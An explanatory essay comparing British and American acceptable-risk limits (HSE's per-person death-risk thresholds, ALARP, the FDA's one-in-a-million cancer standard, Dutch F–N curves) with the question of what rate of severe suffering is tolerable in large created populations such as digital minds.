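# Acceptable-risk limits in safety regulation as a model for tolerable rates of suffering in created populations

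## Per-person risk limits and the idea of a tolerable rate of suffering

Safety regulators expect electricity, air travel, chemical manufacture and many other activities to kill people every year. They still permit these activities as long as each person exposed to the danger has only a small chance of dying from it. An acceptable-risk limit is the highest chance they allow, such as one in a million per year.

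Population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how many beings should exist and how good their lives should be, has a similar problem. A very large population will probably include some lives of terrible suffering, even if most of its members live well. Anyone able to create such a population would have to decide how many terrible lives are too many. The regulators' method might help if the limit applied to the share of the population that may suffer severely instead of each person's chance of death. No published work appears to develop this comparison in full. The relevant material is spread across separate literatures on industrial safety, fertility treatment, animal breeding, the measurement of welfare and the ethics of creating people.

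### A large population with a few terrible lives

Suppose a society can create a trillion new beings. It has good grounds to expect that nearly all of them will live happily and that about one in a million will live in torment from beginning to end. Those who favour growth emphasise that 999,999 out of every million will do well. Those who hold suffering-focused views, which prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness, point to the million tormented lives that would not occur if the society created no one.

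The figures are invented, but writers on the far future take cases like this seriously. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. They argue that if even a small fraction of these lives were hellish, the suffering would vastly exceed all that has occurred on Earth so far. If one in a million of these minds were in torment, that would be 10^19 beings around one star.

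In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe how quickly the population of digital minds could grow if some software had conscious experiences. Anyone with the hardware can copy a program exactly and immediately, so population growth that takes humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. They are hopeful about these lives, since designers could leave out much of the pain that animals evolved to feel. They also allow that misery beyond anything humans can feel might be possible.

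Magnus Vinding, a defender of suffering-focused ethics, calls this case the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem" in his *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*. He asks whether any amount of good can outweigh the extreme and incessant suffering of, say, trillions of beings, even if they are a small minority. His book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) has a version with a single victim, in which someone offers a hundred dollars on condition that another person undergoes the worst imaginable torture for an hour. Vinding thinks few people would defend accepting. The example shows that a small gain cannot justify extreme suffering, but it leaves open whether a vast gain could.

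Classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering as symmetrical. According to Sotala and Gloor, they might accept astronomical numbers of suffering individuals if this were unavoidable in creating even more happiness. Ordinary opinion may lean the same way. In *Summary: The weight of suffering*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Southan reports that most people seem to think the painless end of all life would be a shame if the future held a high enough ratio of happy lives to tortured ones. This is an impression, not a survey result, and people may judge differently when deciding whether to create a world rather than whether to end an existing one.

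### Why safety regulation looks like a model

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, has explained its reasoning about risk unusually fully. It first did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), and then for hazards in general in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE still presents the 2001 document as the description of how it makes decisions, on a web page updated in July 2024.

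HSE gives the example of electricity, which kills a number of people every year, at an individual risk of around one in a million, but which HSE says saves many more lives by lighting and heating homes and running life-support machines. A regulator who allows an electricity supply on this basis knows that some people will die from it, but not which ones.

Individual risk is the probability that a given person is harmed, per year or per lifetime. An example is the yearly chance that someone who lives half a mile from a chemical works dies in an accident there. Societal risk is the risk of many people being harmed, judged by the number of victims rather than by each person's probability of harm. An example is the risk of an explosion at the works that kills fifty people on a nearby housing estate. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses "societal risk" more narrowly, for the risk of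 multiple deaths in a single event.

A limit on individual risk looks like a limit on a rate because of how risks add up. If each of *N* people has the same chance *p* of dying, the expected number of deaths is *N* × *p*. If the deaths are also independent, the share who die approaches *p* as *N* grows. In a country of 60 million where each person has an annual risk of one in a million, about 60 people die each year, give or take eight or so. In a population of a trillion, the figure is a million deaths, give or take a thousand. At that size, a regulator who caps everyone's chance at one in a million has in effect allowed one death per million people. The step from "each person may run this risk" to "this share of people may be victims" then seems to need no further argument.

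How well a per-person risk predicts the share of people harmed depends on whether the risks are independent. Each resident near a possible explosion can have the same small chance of death, even though the explosion would kill either all of them or none. Copied minds could be more like these residents than like electricity users, whose risks are more independent, because a flaw in the original would recur in every copy.

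HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People live with a tolerable risk to secure a benefit, provided that someone keeps it under control and reduces it where practicable. A miner, for example, runs a risk of death at work for his pay. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that regulators do not usually ask for further reduction, as with the average risk of death from domestic gas. A middle region lies between that level and the level at which HSE would refuse an activity outright. Those who create a risk in this region must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They must fit a guard to a machine, for instance, unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where major accidents are possible, confirms that risks in the middle region are tolerable only when they are ALARP.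 Anyone who borrows the limit without this continuing duty to reduce risk therefore leaves out an essential part of the system.

Per-person risk limits are an attractive model for the trillion-being case because they let regulators avoid both forbidding every activity with a foreseeable victim and permitting anything with a large enough benefit. Banning every activity that foreseeably causes deaths would close the roads, and supporters of growth can ask why a ban on all foreseeable torment should be any more reasonable.

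### Terms for populations that someone creates

A created population consists of beings that someone chose to create, such as a herd that a farmer breeds or digital minds that a company runs. Its suffering rate is the share of its members whose lives contain severe suffering above a stated level. If ten thousand members of a population of ten billion suffer that badly, the rate is one in a million.

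A life not worth living is worse for the one who lives it than no life at all, for example a life of unbroken agony from birth to death. A woman who endures a year of agony and then has sixty good years may count towards the suffering rate, even though her life is well worth living. A limit that includes her differs from one that covers only lives of unbroken agony, so a proposed percentage is incomplete unless it is clear which limit applies.

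Risks can be judged ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by how people in fact fare. HSE observed that traffic killed over 5,000 people a year in Britain and that this did not stop anyone from using the roads. Each traveller faced a small risk ex ante and had a good reason to make the journey, but ex post, those who died had lost their lives for the convenience of the rest. Regulators who set limits on individual risk work mainly ex ante. In the trillion-being case, supporters of growth would like to do the same and say that each being had excellent prospects, while opponents describe what happened to the million.

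### Three questions about a rate

Someone who asks what rate of suffering is tolerable may want to know whether the population would be good on balance, whether creating it is permissible, or whether people with opposed values could agree to it.

Whether a population is good on balance depends on how heavily a terrible life counts. Sotala and Gloor use a simplified scale on which a predominantly happy life scores +1, never existing scores 0 and a predominantly unhappy life scores −1. The population in the opening case scores very well on that scale, and its total would stay positive as long as the happy outnumbered the unhappy. But a life of torment may be far worse than a happy life is good. If such a life scores −*w* and *r* is the share of such lives, the total is positive whenever *r* is less than 1/(1 + *w*). The limit is one half if *w* is 1, and one in a million if *w* is 999,999.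 The size of the population cancels out, so those who add up welfare in this way can express the limit as a rate.

Other views of value rule out any tolerable rate above zero. Mogensen examines lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, which holds that there is a level of lifetime suffering that no amount of happiness in others can outweigh. On this view, a single life with that much suffering makes a population of any size worse than no population. Southan also describes a weaker version, on which happiness cannot outweigh a certain number of tortured lives, perhaps a very high one. This version limits the number of victims, so any fixed rate above zero would exceed the limit in a large enough population. Mogensen finds the stronger view counterintuitive, although he derives it from premises he considers plausible.

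Southan points out that a theory of how good populations are does not by itself tell us how to act. Even if humanity's survival made the population worse, there might be reasons to secure that survival, such as the meaning that a human future gives to present lives. A population could also be good on balance even though creating it violated someone's rights, for instance the rights of a mind that suffers enormously and cannot escape.

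Regulators' limits mainly concern this question of permission, since they determine whether an activity may go ahead. HSE's framework for judging risks combines three criteria. The equity-based criterion gives every individual an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and no benefit to others can justify a risk above the limit. Under the utility-based criterion, the regulator compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The technology-based criterion treats a risk as satisfactorily controlled once those responsible for it use state-of-the-art precautions. An advocate of a tolerable suffering rate would have to say which of these criteria supports it. The equity-based criterion is hard to invoke because it starts from what each person is owed.

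Agreement between rival parties is a more modest aim. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider how well a future society could do if its members agreed only partly about morality and traded or compromised over the rest. A limit on the rate of suffering might be one term of such a bargain. Supporters of growth would accept the limit, and their opponents would stop resisting growth that stayed within it. Someone who believed that no happiness outweighs a tortured life could still accept the bargain if the likely alternative were a higher rate. Sotala and Gloor prefer to look for measures that both sides can support without any trade-off. Where such measures exist, the parties don't need to agree on a number.

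Encouragingly, HSE says that a tolerable risk need not be acceptable to everyone. A society settles on a limit through public argument and elected institutions, and people who dislike the limit can live under it. But this process is only weak evidence that the limit is right, and the result binds only those who had some part in reaching it.

### What the comparison needs

Four conditions have to hold before a regulator's limit can tell us anything about a suffering rate.

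A limit on the risk of death can guide a limit on the risk of torment only if there is some rate for converting one harm into the other. HSE has proposed numerical criteria only for very limited categories of risk, chiefly risks of death, and many people think that some conditions are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom said this of being unable to get out of bed or relying on a feeding tube to live. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that the patients were judging imagined conditions. Those conditions are also much less severe than lifelong torment. Even deaths are not fully comparable with one another. HSE warned that treating a cancer death decades after exposure to radiation as equal to a sudden death in an accident biases the comparison.

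Those at risk must also stand to benefit. People tolerate industrial risks in return for jobs, cheaper goods and reliable electricity, and most of those at risk share in these benefits. But the people who bear the most risk are often not the ones who benefit most. In HSE's example, a dam endangers the people who live near it and mainly serves people further away. A being whose whole life is torment gets no benefit at all, unless its earlier chance of a good life counts as one.

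Someone must be able to measure the rate of suffering. Deaths are easy to count, but HSE notes that even a death rate means little until we know whose risk it describes. Its example is that a national average for hang-gliding accidents is useless to people who hang-glide. To measure suffering, an observer must first decide what level counts as severe and then detect it in others. The time period also matters, because regulators usually state limits per year, whereas a suffering rate applies to whole lives. A yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about one in 12,500 over eighty years.

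Digital minds would make the count even harder. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and they leave open whether an exact copy is a new individual. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) focuses on the number of individual digital minds, while an earlier expert survey it discusses was about their collective capacity for welfare. The same population could have quite different suffering rates on the two measures.

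Finally, the risk must be justifiable to the people it harms. HSE holds that the final judgement on a risk belongs partly to "the people who have to bear the risks". A regulator can tell a dead traveller's family that he used the roads, gained from them and had a vote on how safe they should be. The tormented members of a created population had no say before they existed. Philosophers also disagree over whether creating them could wrong them when they would otherwise never have lived (the non-identity problem), and over whether the happiness of other new lives counts in favour of creating anyone (the procreation asymmetry).

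## What regulators' documents say and where the numbers came from

*Reducing risks, protecting people* sets HSE's limits on a person's chance of dying in a year at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes a risk. HSE would normally refuse an activity above these limits, whatever its benefits. It treats risks below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both workers and the public. Risks in between fall under the ALARP duty to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable.

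These figures are guidelines. HSE allows exceptions, such as for rescuers who briefly take an intolerable risk to save lives, and accepts that a limit may suit one society but not another.

People will take an acceptable risk "pretty well as it is", as HSE put it in its earlier document on nuclear power stations, but they expect someone to keep reducing a tolerable one. A chemical works that exposes its neighbours to a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 is within the limit, but the firm may still have to reduce the risk further.

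### The duty to reduce a risk that is already within the limit

This duty is older than the limits. The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949, and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff updated in April 2023, still uses that definition. Under that definition, the owner must prove that the money, time and trouble needed to avert the risk would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

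Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is less demanding than ALARP, because it supports a precaution only when the benefits exceed the costs. Suppose a safety valve costs £300,000 and would prevent harm worth £200,000. Ordinary analysis would reject it, but under ALARP the firm might still have to fit it. HSE illustrates the test for gross disproportion only with extreme examples. It considers £1 million grossly disproportionate for saving five workers from bruised knees, but not for preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people. When the risk is larger, costs can exceed benefits by more before they count as grossly disproportionate, but HSE offers no formula.

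Firms must still make any reasonably practicable reduction when a risk is below one in a million, though HSE seldom asks for more at that level. Under such a system, someone who could halve the number of tormented lives in a created population at small cost would have to do so, even if the rate were already one in a million. HSE tells its staff that a risk that is ALARP can still injure or kill someone, because only stopping the activity removes the risk entirely.

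HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,400 in construction. HSE had derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries did much better. A suffering rate modelled on the upper limits alone would therefore copy figures that British industry as a whole hardly ever approaches.

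### How HSE arrived at its figures

HSE based its limit for workers on the risks they already ran. A yearly death risk of around 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Miners at the coal face, roofers and offshore oil workers were near that level. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers exceeded it. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 was a reasonable dividing line.

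A Royal Society study group had already concluded in 1983 that a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 at work might be acceptable, according to radiation-safety notes from the University of Glasgow. King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* links the same figure to the British radiation rules of 1985. Scientists expected a yearly dose of 50 millisieverts to give about one person in 1,600 a fatal cancer, and regulators adopted that dose as the workers' limit because the risk was below 1 in 1,000.

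HSE set the limit for the public at a tenth of the workers' maximum. It thought it clear that nobody living near a hazardous plant should face a higher risk than that, and it noted that the resulting limit, 1 in 10,000 a year, happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic.

Workers are allowed to run a higher risk partly because they are paid and consent to it. According to the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*, the American workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), presumes that workers will accept more risk than people who gain little from it. People run even larger risks for their own purposes. HSE put the yearly risk of solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend, for example, at 1 in 100. It put a woman's risk of dying from having a child at about 1 in 13,000, which it said would not deter a woman who wanted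 one. The University of Glasgow notes that radiation dose limits also exclude what patients receive in treatment. A being who does not yet exist cannot refuse a risk, so the workers' limit is the wrong one to borrow for a created population.

HSE based its figure of one in a million a year on risks that people ignore. It is roughly the yearly risk of being electrocuted at home, and about a hundredth of the risk of dying in traffic. HSE added that a person's yearly risk of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is already about 1 in 100, so another one in a million barely changes it.

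All three figures describe risks that people in Britain already put up with, which does not show that they were right to do so. A miner with few other jobs to choose from may have accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 because he needed the wage. If the creator of a population set its limit in the same way, from the share of existing people or farmed animals that suffer severely, the limit could be far above one in a million. More suffering in the existing world would make the limit more lenient.

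Michael Barnes QC, who led the public inquiry into a new nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, proposed stricter figures, including an average risk for workers of 1 in 5,000 a year across a plant. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability, because the average depends on who counts as a worker. A firm can lower it by including staff who never go near the radiation, without making anyone safer. A suffering rate has the same weakness, because adding a billion happy beings would lower it but would not help those in torment.

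Barnes proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, where it was broadly achievable. HSE is similarly strict about new housing near chemical plants, advising against most significant developments where a hypothetical resident would run a yearly risk of death above 10 in a million. It reasons that refusing new houses is relatively cheap, while making an existing site safer is expensive. By that reasoning, the limit should be stricter for a population not yet created than for one that already exists. The parallel is imperfect because would-be residents can live somewhere else, but the only alternative for uncreated beings is not to live at all.

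### How one in a million began in the United States

The American figure has a separate history that began with food. In 1958 Congress adopted the Delaney Clause, which barred any food additive that causes cancer in animals. Rodricks, who joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a scientist in 1965, describes this period in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019). He recounts that federal authorities had a method of finding safe levels of exposure to other toxic substances, but came to treat carcinogens as a separate class.

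Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in cranberries, and the federal health secretary advised people not to buy any. The health department then asked the National Cancer Institute to help decide which levels of carcinogens were safe. Nathan Mantel, a statistician there, had to work out how many laboratory animals a safety test needs, and for that he needed a definition of "safe". In a 1961 paper, he and Ray Bryan assumed for the sake of discussion that it meant 1 chance in 100 million of developing cancer. Mantel later said of this number, "We just pulled it out of a hat," according to Kelly's *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991).

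The FDA needed a number because of an exception in the law that let farmers give livestock a carcinogenic drug, such as the growth promoter diethylstilbestrol, as long as an approved test found no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. But every chemical test misses residues below some level. Cooper (1985), the agency's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, describes its proposed solution in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*. A test had to be sensitive enough to detect any residue that might carry more than a set lifetime risk of cancer. The agency would disregard any smaller residue that the test missed.

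A 1973 FDA proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, used Mantel and Bryan's risk limit of 1 in 100 million. The FDA later relaxed this to 1 in 1 million. The National Academies say it did so in response to public comment, though Kelly reports that only two comments arrived.

The sources disagree about the date of the change. Kelly says that the FDA issued a final rule with the new figure in 1977, while the National Academies cite a notice of 1979. Cooper mentions notices from both years and says that the agency had still not made the proposal final in 1985. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations as of August 2026, *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), date from 31 December 1987, so whatever the FDA issued in 1977 did not settle the matter.

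In the preamble to its final rule, the FDA called a residue's risk insignificant if the maximum lifetime risk of cancer to the test animal was on the order of one in a million, and it used this level to define "no residue". Lawyers at the Justice Department later concluded that there was no legal support for defining a residue with an insignificant risk as "no residue", and the agency deleted the definition in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"*.

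By 1991 many American agencies were using one in a million. To find out why, Kelly, who worked at Delta Toxicology, searched the literature and then telephoned the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Greenpeace and many others. None of the officials whose agencies used the number knew its basis. One person had assumed that people liked the sound of "one in a million". Another thought it was the chance of a lightning strike, which HSE puts at one in ten million a year.

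Kelly complains that regulators turned a screening level into a safety limit. The FDA had used a risk of one in a million as the level below which it need not investigate further, and had said that this did not define an acceptable amount of residue in meat. Officials in charge of hazardous waste sites then treated it as the most risk they could allow. She compares this to treating a car as stationary below one mile an hour and then making that the speed limit on the highway. If she is right, the FDA originally used the figure to decide when to stop investigating, and it had nothing to do with how many victims a benefit can justify.

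The FDA moved partway from the first use to the second. In 1979, Cooper explains, a federal appeals court told the agency that it could overlook traces of a chemical migrating from plastic bottles into soft drinks if they clearly raised no safety concern. The next year the FDA decided that a hair dye could contain lead acetate, although lead causes cancer in animals. Very little lead passed through the scalp, and the agency estimated a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million. By 1985 it had accepted the principle that manufacturers may deliberately add a carcinogen to a product if the risk is minimal.

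A number chosen arbitrarily can still be reasonable. Kelly objected mainly to the billions of dollars that clean-ups cost. Shrader-Frechette (2024) defends one in a million as a level of negligible risk, based on research by Finkel and Johnson into how people judge the size of risks.

### The benzene decision and the range for cancer risks

OSHA's policy in the 1970s was to reduce workplace carcinogens as far as technology allowed, and it set a standard for benzene, an industrial chemical, on this basis. The Supreme Court struck the standard down in 1980. As *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* explains, the Court held that OSHA could regulate benzene only if it first found a significant risk of harm. This pushed agencies to put numbers on risks before deciding which ones to regulate.

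The Court suggested that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 from work would be significant, and that OSHA should compare a risk with others common at work. The National Academies give 1984 figures for such a comparison. Over a 45-year working life, about 3 in 1,000 employees of private companies with more than ten staff would die at work. The figure was 8 to 19 in 1,000 in mining, and 1 to 2 in 1,000 in low-hazard work such as services.

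OSHA's later limits left some workers with a much higher risk than the Court's figure. The National Academies report an estimated 5 to 16 cancers per 1,000 workers exposed to benzene at the permitted level, and 39 per 1,000 for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics. OSHA called such risks acceptable without claiming they were insignificant. Spread over 45 years, 39 in 1,000 comes to nearly 1 in 1,000 a year, which would be tolerable at best in HSE's terms.

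The EPA settled on its range after a lawsuit over vinyl chloride. A federal appeals court ordered it to identify an acceptable level of risk from carcinogens in the air, as Travis and Hattemer-Frey describe in *Determining an acceptable level of risk* (1988). The agency decided that a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 to the most exposed person might be acceptable. It would then add a margin of safety, so that as many people as possible faced a risk of no more than 1 in 1 million.

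The EPA has repeatedly refused to adopt one figure for all the laws it enforces. According to Kelly, under its 1990 rules for hazardous waste sites, 1 in a million was the starting point for discussion and risks of up to 1 in 10,000 were generally acceptable. Federal agencies as a whole did not keep to 1 in a million either. The National Academies cite a finding by Travis and Hattemer-Frey that 70% of regulated carcinogens still carried an estimated lifetime risk above that level, and 30% carried a risk above 1 in 10,000. The World Health Organization used 1 in 100,000 for drinking water without saying how it chose the figure.

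### Yearly risks and lifetime risks

HSE's one in a million is a risk of death per year, whereas the FDA and the EPA use the phrase for a risk of cancer over a whole lifetime. If someone faces the same yearly risk *p* for *n* years, the chance of harm at some point is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to *n* × *p* when the total is small. Over 70 years, one in a million a year comes to about 7 in 100,000, or 1 in 14,000, so the British "one in a million" allows about seventy times as much risk as the American one.

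| Figure | As the regulator states it | Over a working life (45 years) or a lifetime (70 years) |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | about 1 in 23 |
| HSE, limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | about 1 in 143 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | about 1 in 14,000 |
| EPA, upper end of range | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1 in 10,000 |
| EPA, lower end of range | 1 in 1,000,000 per lifetime | 1 in 1,000,000 |

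The EPA's most lenient figure is a little above the level at which HSE usually stops asking for improvements. In the trillion-being case, a lifetime limit of one in a million permits a million tormented lives. If the British figures applied to each year of a 70-year life, the one for broadly acceptable risk would permit 70 million tormented lives, and the limit for the public about 7 billion.

The number of causes matters as well as the number of years. HSE presented a 1 in 10,000 risk of death as the most anyone should face from a single large plant, and a 1 in a million risk as broadly acceptable for a single cause of death. A suffering rate includes everyone who suffers severely, whatever the cause. If members of a created population could come to suffer severely in a hundred independent ways, each with a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, about 1 in 10,000 of them would suffer severely.

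### Upper bounds and observed deaths

Most of the American cancer figures are calculations. No laboratory can test enough rats to observe a one-in-a-million effect, so scientists give the animals large doses and estimate the risk from a small one. Under the linear method that the FDA came to use, the risk falls in proportion to the dose. If a dose gave cancer to one rat in ten, a dose 100,000 times smaller would carry an estimated risk of one in a million.

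Regulators choose cautious methods for this step, so the result is an upper bound. According to teaching material from the Open University, the actual risk is probably much lower than the estimate and could be zero, but is quite unlikely to be higher. The EPA's figure of 1 in 10,000 also applies to the most exposed person, who might live beside a factory, and most of the neighbours will face a lower risk. If a million people live near the factory and the estimated risk to the most exposed of them is one in a million, the expected number of extra cancers is probably below one, and there may be none.

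HSE calculates some risks for hypothetical people, such as a healthy worker who spends exactly forty hours a week near a chemical, but its figures for traffic, mining and electricity come from counts of people who died.

The trillion-being case is closer to these counts than to the cancer estimates, because the society expects about a million beings to live in torment. An American regulator who approves a chemical at an estimated risk of one in a million believes the true risk is probably lower, and perhaps zero. Her decision is therefore weak precedent for accepting a known rate of victims. It would be better precedent for a creator with strong evidence that the rate was at most one in a million and might well be zero.

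Observed rates can mislead too, because they are averages. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks on gas heaters, because their tenants, many of them young, faced a much higher risk than average.

### Mistakes in applying the British figures

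The British framework has spread beyond HSE to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which puts the tolerability of risk at the centre of its decisions. But Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, argue that firms often misuse the figures. They rely largely on errors they encountered as risk consultants, so they cannot say how common the errors are. They do cite an HSE finding that firms generally justified their targets poorly in one widely used type of safety study.

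One mistake is to compare the risk from a single accident with a limit that covers all the hazards a person faces. A worker exposed to twenty possible accidents, each exactly at the limit, would face about twenty times the limit in total. Stanley and colleagues count every hazard a person is exposed to, at work and at home. This is stricter than HSE's 1992 wording, which referred to a single plant, so even specialists can differ over what the limit covers.

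Stanley and colleagues write that the tolerable level of individual risk does not change with the number of people exposed. Some firms also make the mistake of dividing the limit by that number, reasoning that if one person may run a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, then ten people may each run only 1 in a million. Only a separate limit on societal risk takes account of how many people an accident would kill.

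## How regulators treat the same risk when more people are exposed

Regulators who relied only on limits on individual risk would judge a hazard by the proportion of people it harms, not the number. An advocate of a fixed suffering rate wants to judge a created population the same way. The best evidence of whether regulators do this is their decisions in particular cases. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) reviewed 132 decisions by American federal agencies about carcinogens.

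### What American agencies did about cancer risks

The reviewers searched the *Federal Register* and its supporting documents for three estimates that officials had: the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person, the number of people exposed and the expected number of extra cancers in the whole group. Many decisions lacked at least one of these. The estimates were upper limits. For the sweetener saccharin, the estimate was 1,200 cancer deaths a year, but the FDA said the true number could be anything from zero to 1,200.

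Travis and colleagues found that agencies always acted on risks above a certain level and never acted on risks below a second, lower level. They call the first group of risks *de manifestis* (obvious) and the second *de minimis* (trifling). Both levels were lower when a hazard threatened the whole country.

| Lifetime risk to the most exposed person | Small group at risk | Whole US population at risk |
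|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | about 4 in 1,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

When more people were exposed, these agencies ignored only lower rates of harm, but those rates meant more victims. At the lower level, they would have ignored a hazard expected to cause one cancer in a group of 10,000 people who all face the same risk. In a country of 230 million, they would have ignored a hazard expected to cause 230 cancers. The population is 23,000 times larger, but the rate is only 100 times lower, so the expected number of victims is 230 times higher.

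The history of the lower level gives less support to stricter limits for large populations. Before 1980, officials generally agreed that a lifetime risk of 1 in a million was negligible, whatever the size of the group. After 1983, agencies left some higher risks unregulated, usually because the total number of cancers would be small. They had relaxed the limit for small groups and kept the old one for the country as a whole.

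The EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that produce phosphorus. It conceded that if it had considered only the most exposed people, "this relatively high risk might well have led to a decision to regulate". But it expected less than one cancer death a year in total, and it also considered the cost. The National Academies report that, for similar reasons, regulators tolerated lifetime risks of about 1 in 1,000 from benzene and 3 in 1,000 from zinc-oxide plants.

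The evidence is limited, despite the number of decisions. Travis and colleagues had both a risk and a population size for only 58 cases, with between 9,700 and 230 million people exposed. They found no strong correlation in these cases between population size and the likelihood of regulation. The two levels in the table depend on the expected number of cancers, which combines the size of the group with the risk to its members, so size may have mattered mainly at the extremes. The reviewers had to add 19 workplace decisions to determine the levels for small groups. Nearly all the decisions behind the two levels date from the 1980s, so they mostly reflect one administration's policy.

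For risks between the two levels, agencies usually regulated when saving a life cost less than $2 million and otherwise did not, although this finding covers only 23 chemicals. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) similarly interpret the review as finding that population size and cost both influenced decisions about smaller risks.

A cost limit of this kind is stricter for larger groups whenever one precaution protects everybody. A $10 million filter that prevents one death in a village is too expensive by this standard, but the same filter near a city might prevent twenty deaths at $500,000 each. A flaw in a mind that someone plans to copy a trillion times would be like the city's pollution, because correcting it once would protect every copy. If each individual needs separate protection, as when every car needs its own airbag, the cost rises in proportion to the number of people, so the limit is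 no stricter for a larger population.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

For chemical works and similar sites, regulators also use an F–N curve, a graph of how often accidents at a site kill *N* or more people. The curve never rises as *N* increases, because every accident that kills at least a hundred people also kills at least ten. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph and compares the site's curve with it.

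The Dutch limit for each site is a frequency of 10⁻³/*N*² a year. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues explain in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that the government devised it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all major hazardous sites.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency under the Dutch limit | Average deaths at that frequency |
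|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 100,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10 million years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in a billion years | 1 in a million years |

(The averages assume that each accident kills exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 people.)

Because the Dutch formula uses *N*², an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. If it used *N* instead, the accident would have to be only ten times as rare, and the average number of deaths would stay the same. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, attributes the steeper line to public aversion to large accidents, since people may react differently to an explosion that kills a thousand than to a thousand separate deaths on the roads. Jonkman and colleagues add that small accidents can pass almost unnoticed while a large one can shock a nation. Dutch authorities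 use the line as a reference point. They may approve a site that exceeds it if they give reasons, and they must also justify approving one that stays within it.

Britain's HSE sets its criterion at a single point, regarding an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. At 50 deaths the Dutch formula gives a limit of 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter. However, the two limits have different roles, because the ALARP duty still applies to a British site below its limit.

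Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines are an inconsistent way to judge risk and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They would prefer regulators to minimise the average harm from accidents.

Suppose a chemical works could have a leak that kills five people once in 50,000 years, or an explosion that kills sixty once in a million years. The leak is within the Dutch limit, but the explosion exceeds it, because the limit allows sixty deaths only once in 3.6 million years. Yet the leak kills more people on average. If the firm can afford to prevent only one of these accidents, it must prevent the explosion to meet the limit, and on average more people will die than if it had prevented the leak. Public aversion to disasters may be a good reason to prepare for them, but a death is equally bad for the person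 who dies whether or not the public notices it.

Jonkman and colleagues also object that the Dutch government applies the same limit line to a filling station and a large chemical works, even though reducing risk costs far more at some sites than at others.

### Scattered deaths from a widespread risk

A small risk spread over a large population can kill as many people as one large accident, but in separate events, as traffic does. If the beings' fates are independent, a suffering rate of one in a million is like traffic deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance that a shared flaw makes the whole population suffer is like an explosion. In a population of a trillion, the expected number of victims is a million in both cases, but aversion to large accidents is a reason to object only to the shared flaw. The steepness of the Dutch line is therefore no argument against a fixed rate of suffering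 that affects beings independently.

An example from TU Delft also suggests that the total matters even when deaths are scattered. A car model has a technical fault that gives each car a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone. If the maker sells a thousand cars, the fault will kill one person in a century on average. If it sells ten million, the fault will kill about a hundred people every year, and the public may no longer accept it, even though no driver's own risk has changed. This is a textbook illustration, not a record of a decision, but it closely matches the case of a growing population with a fixed suffering rate.

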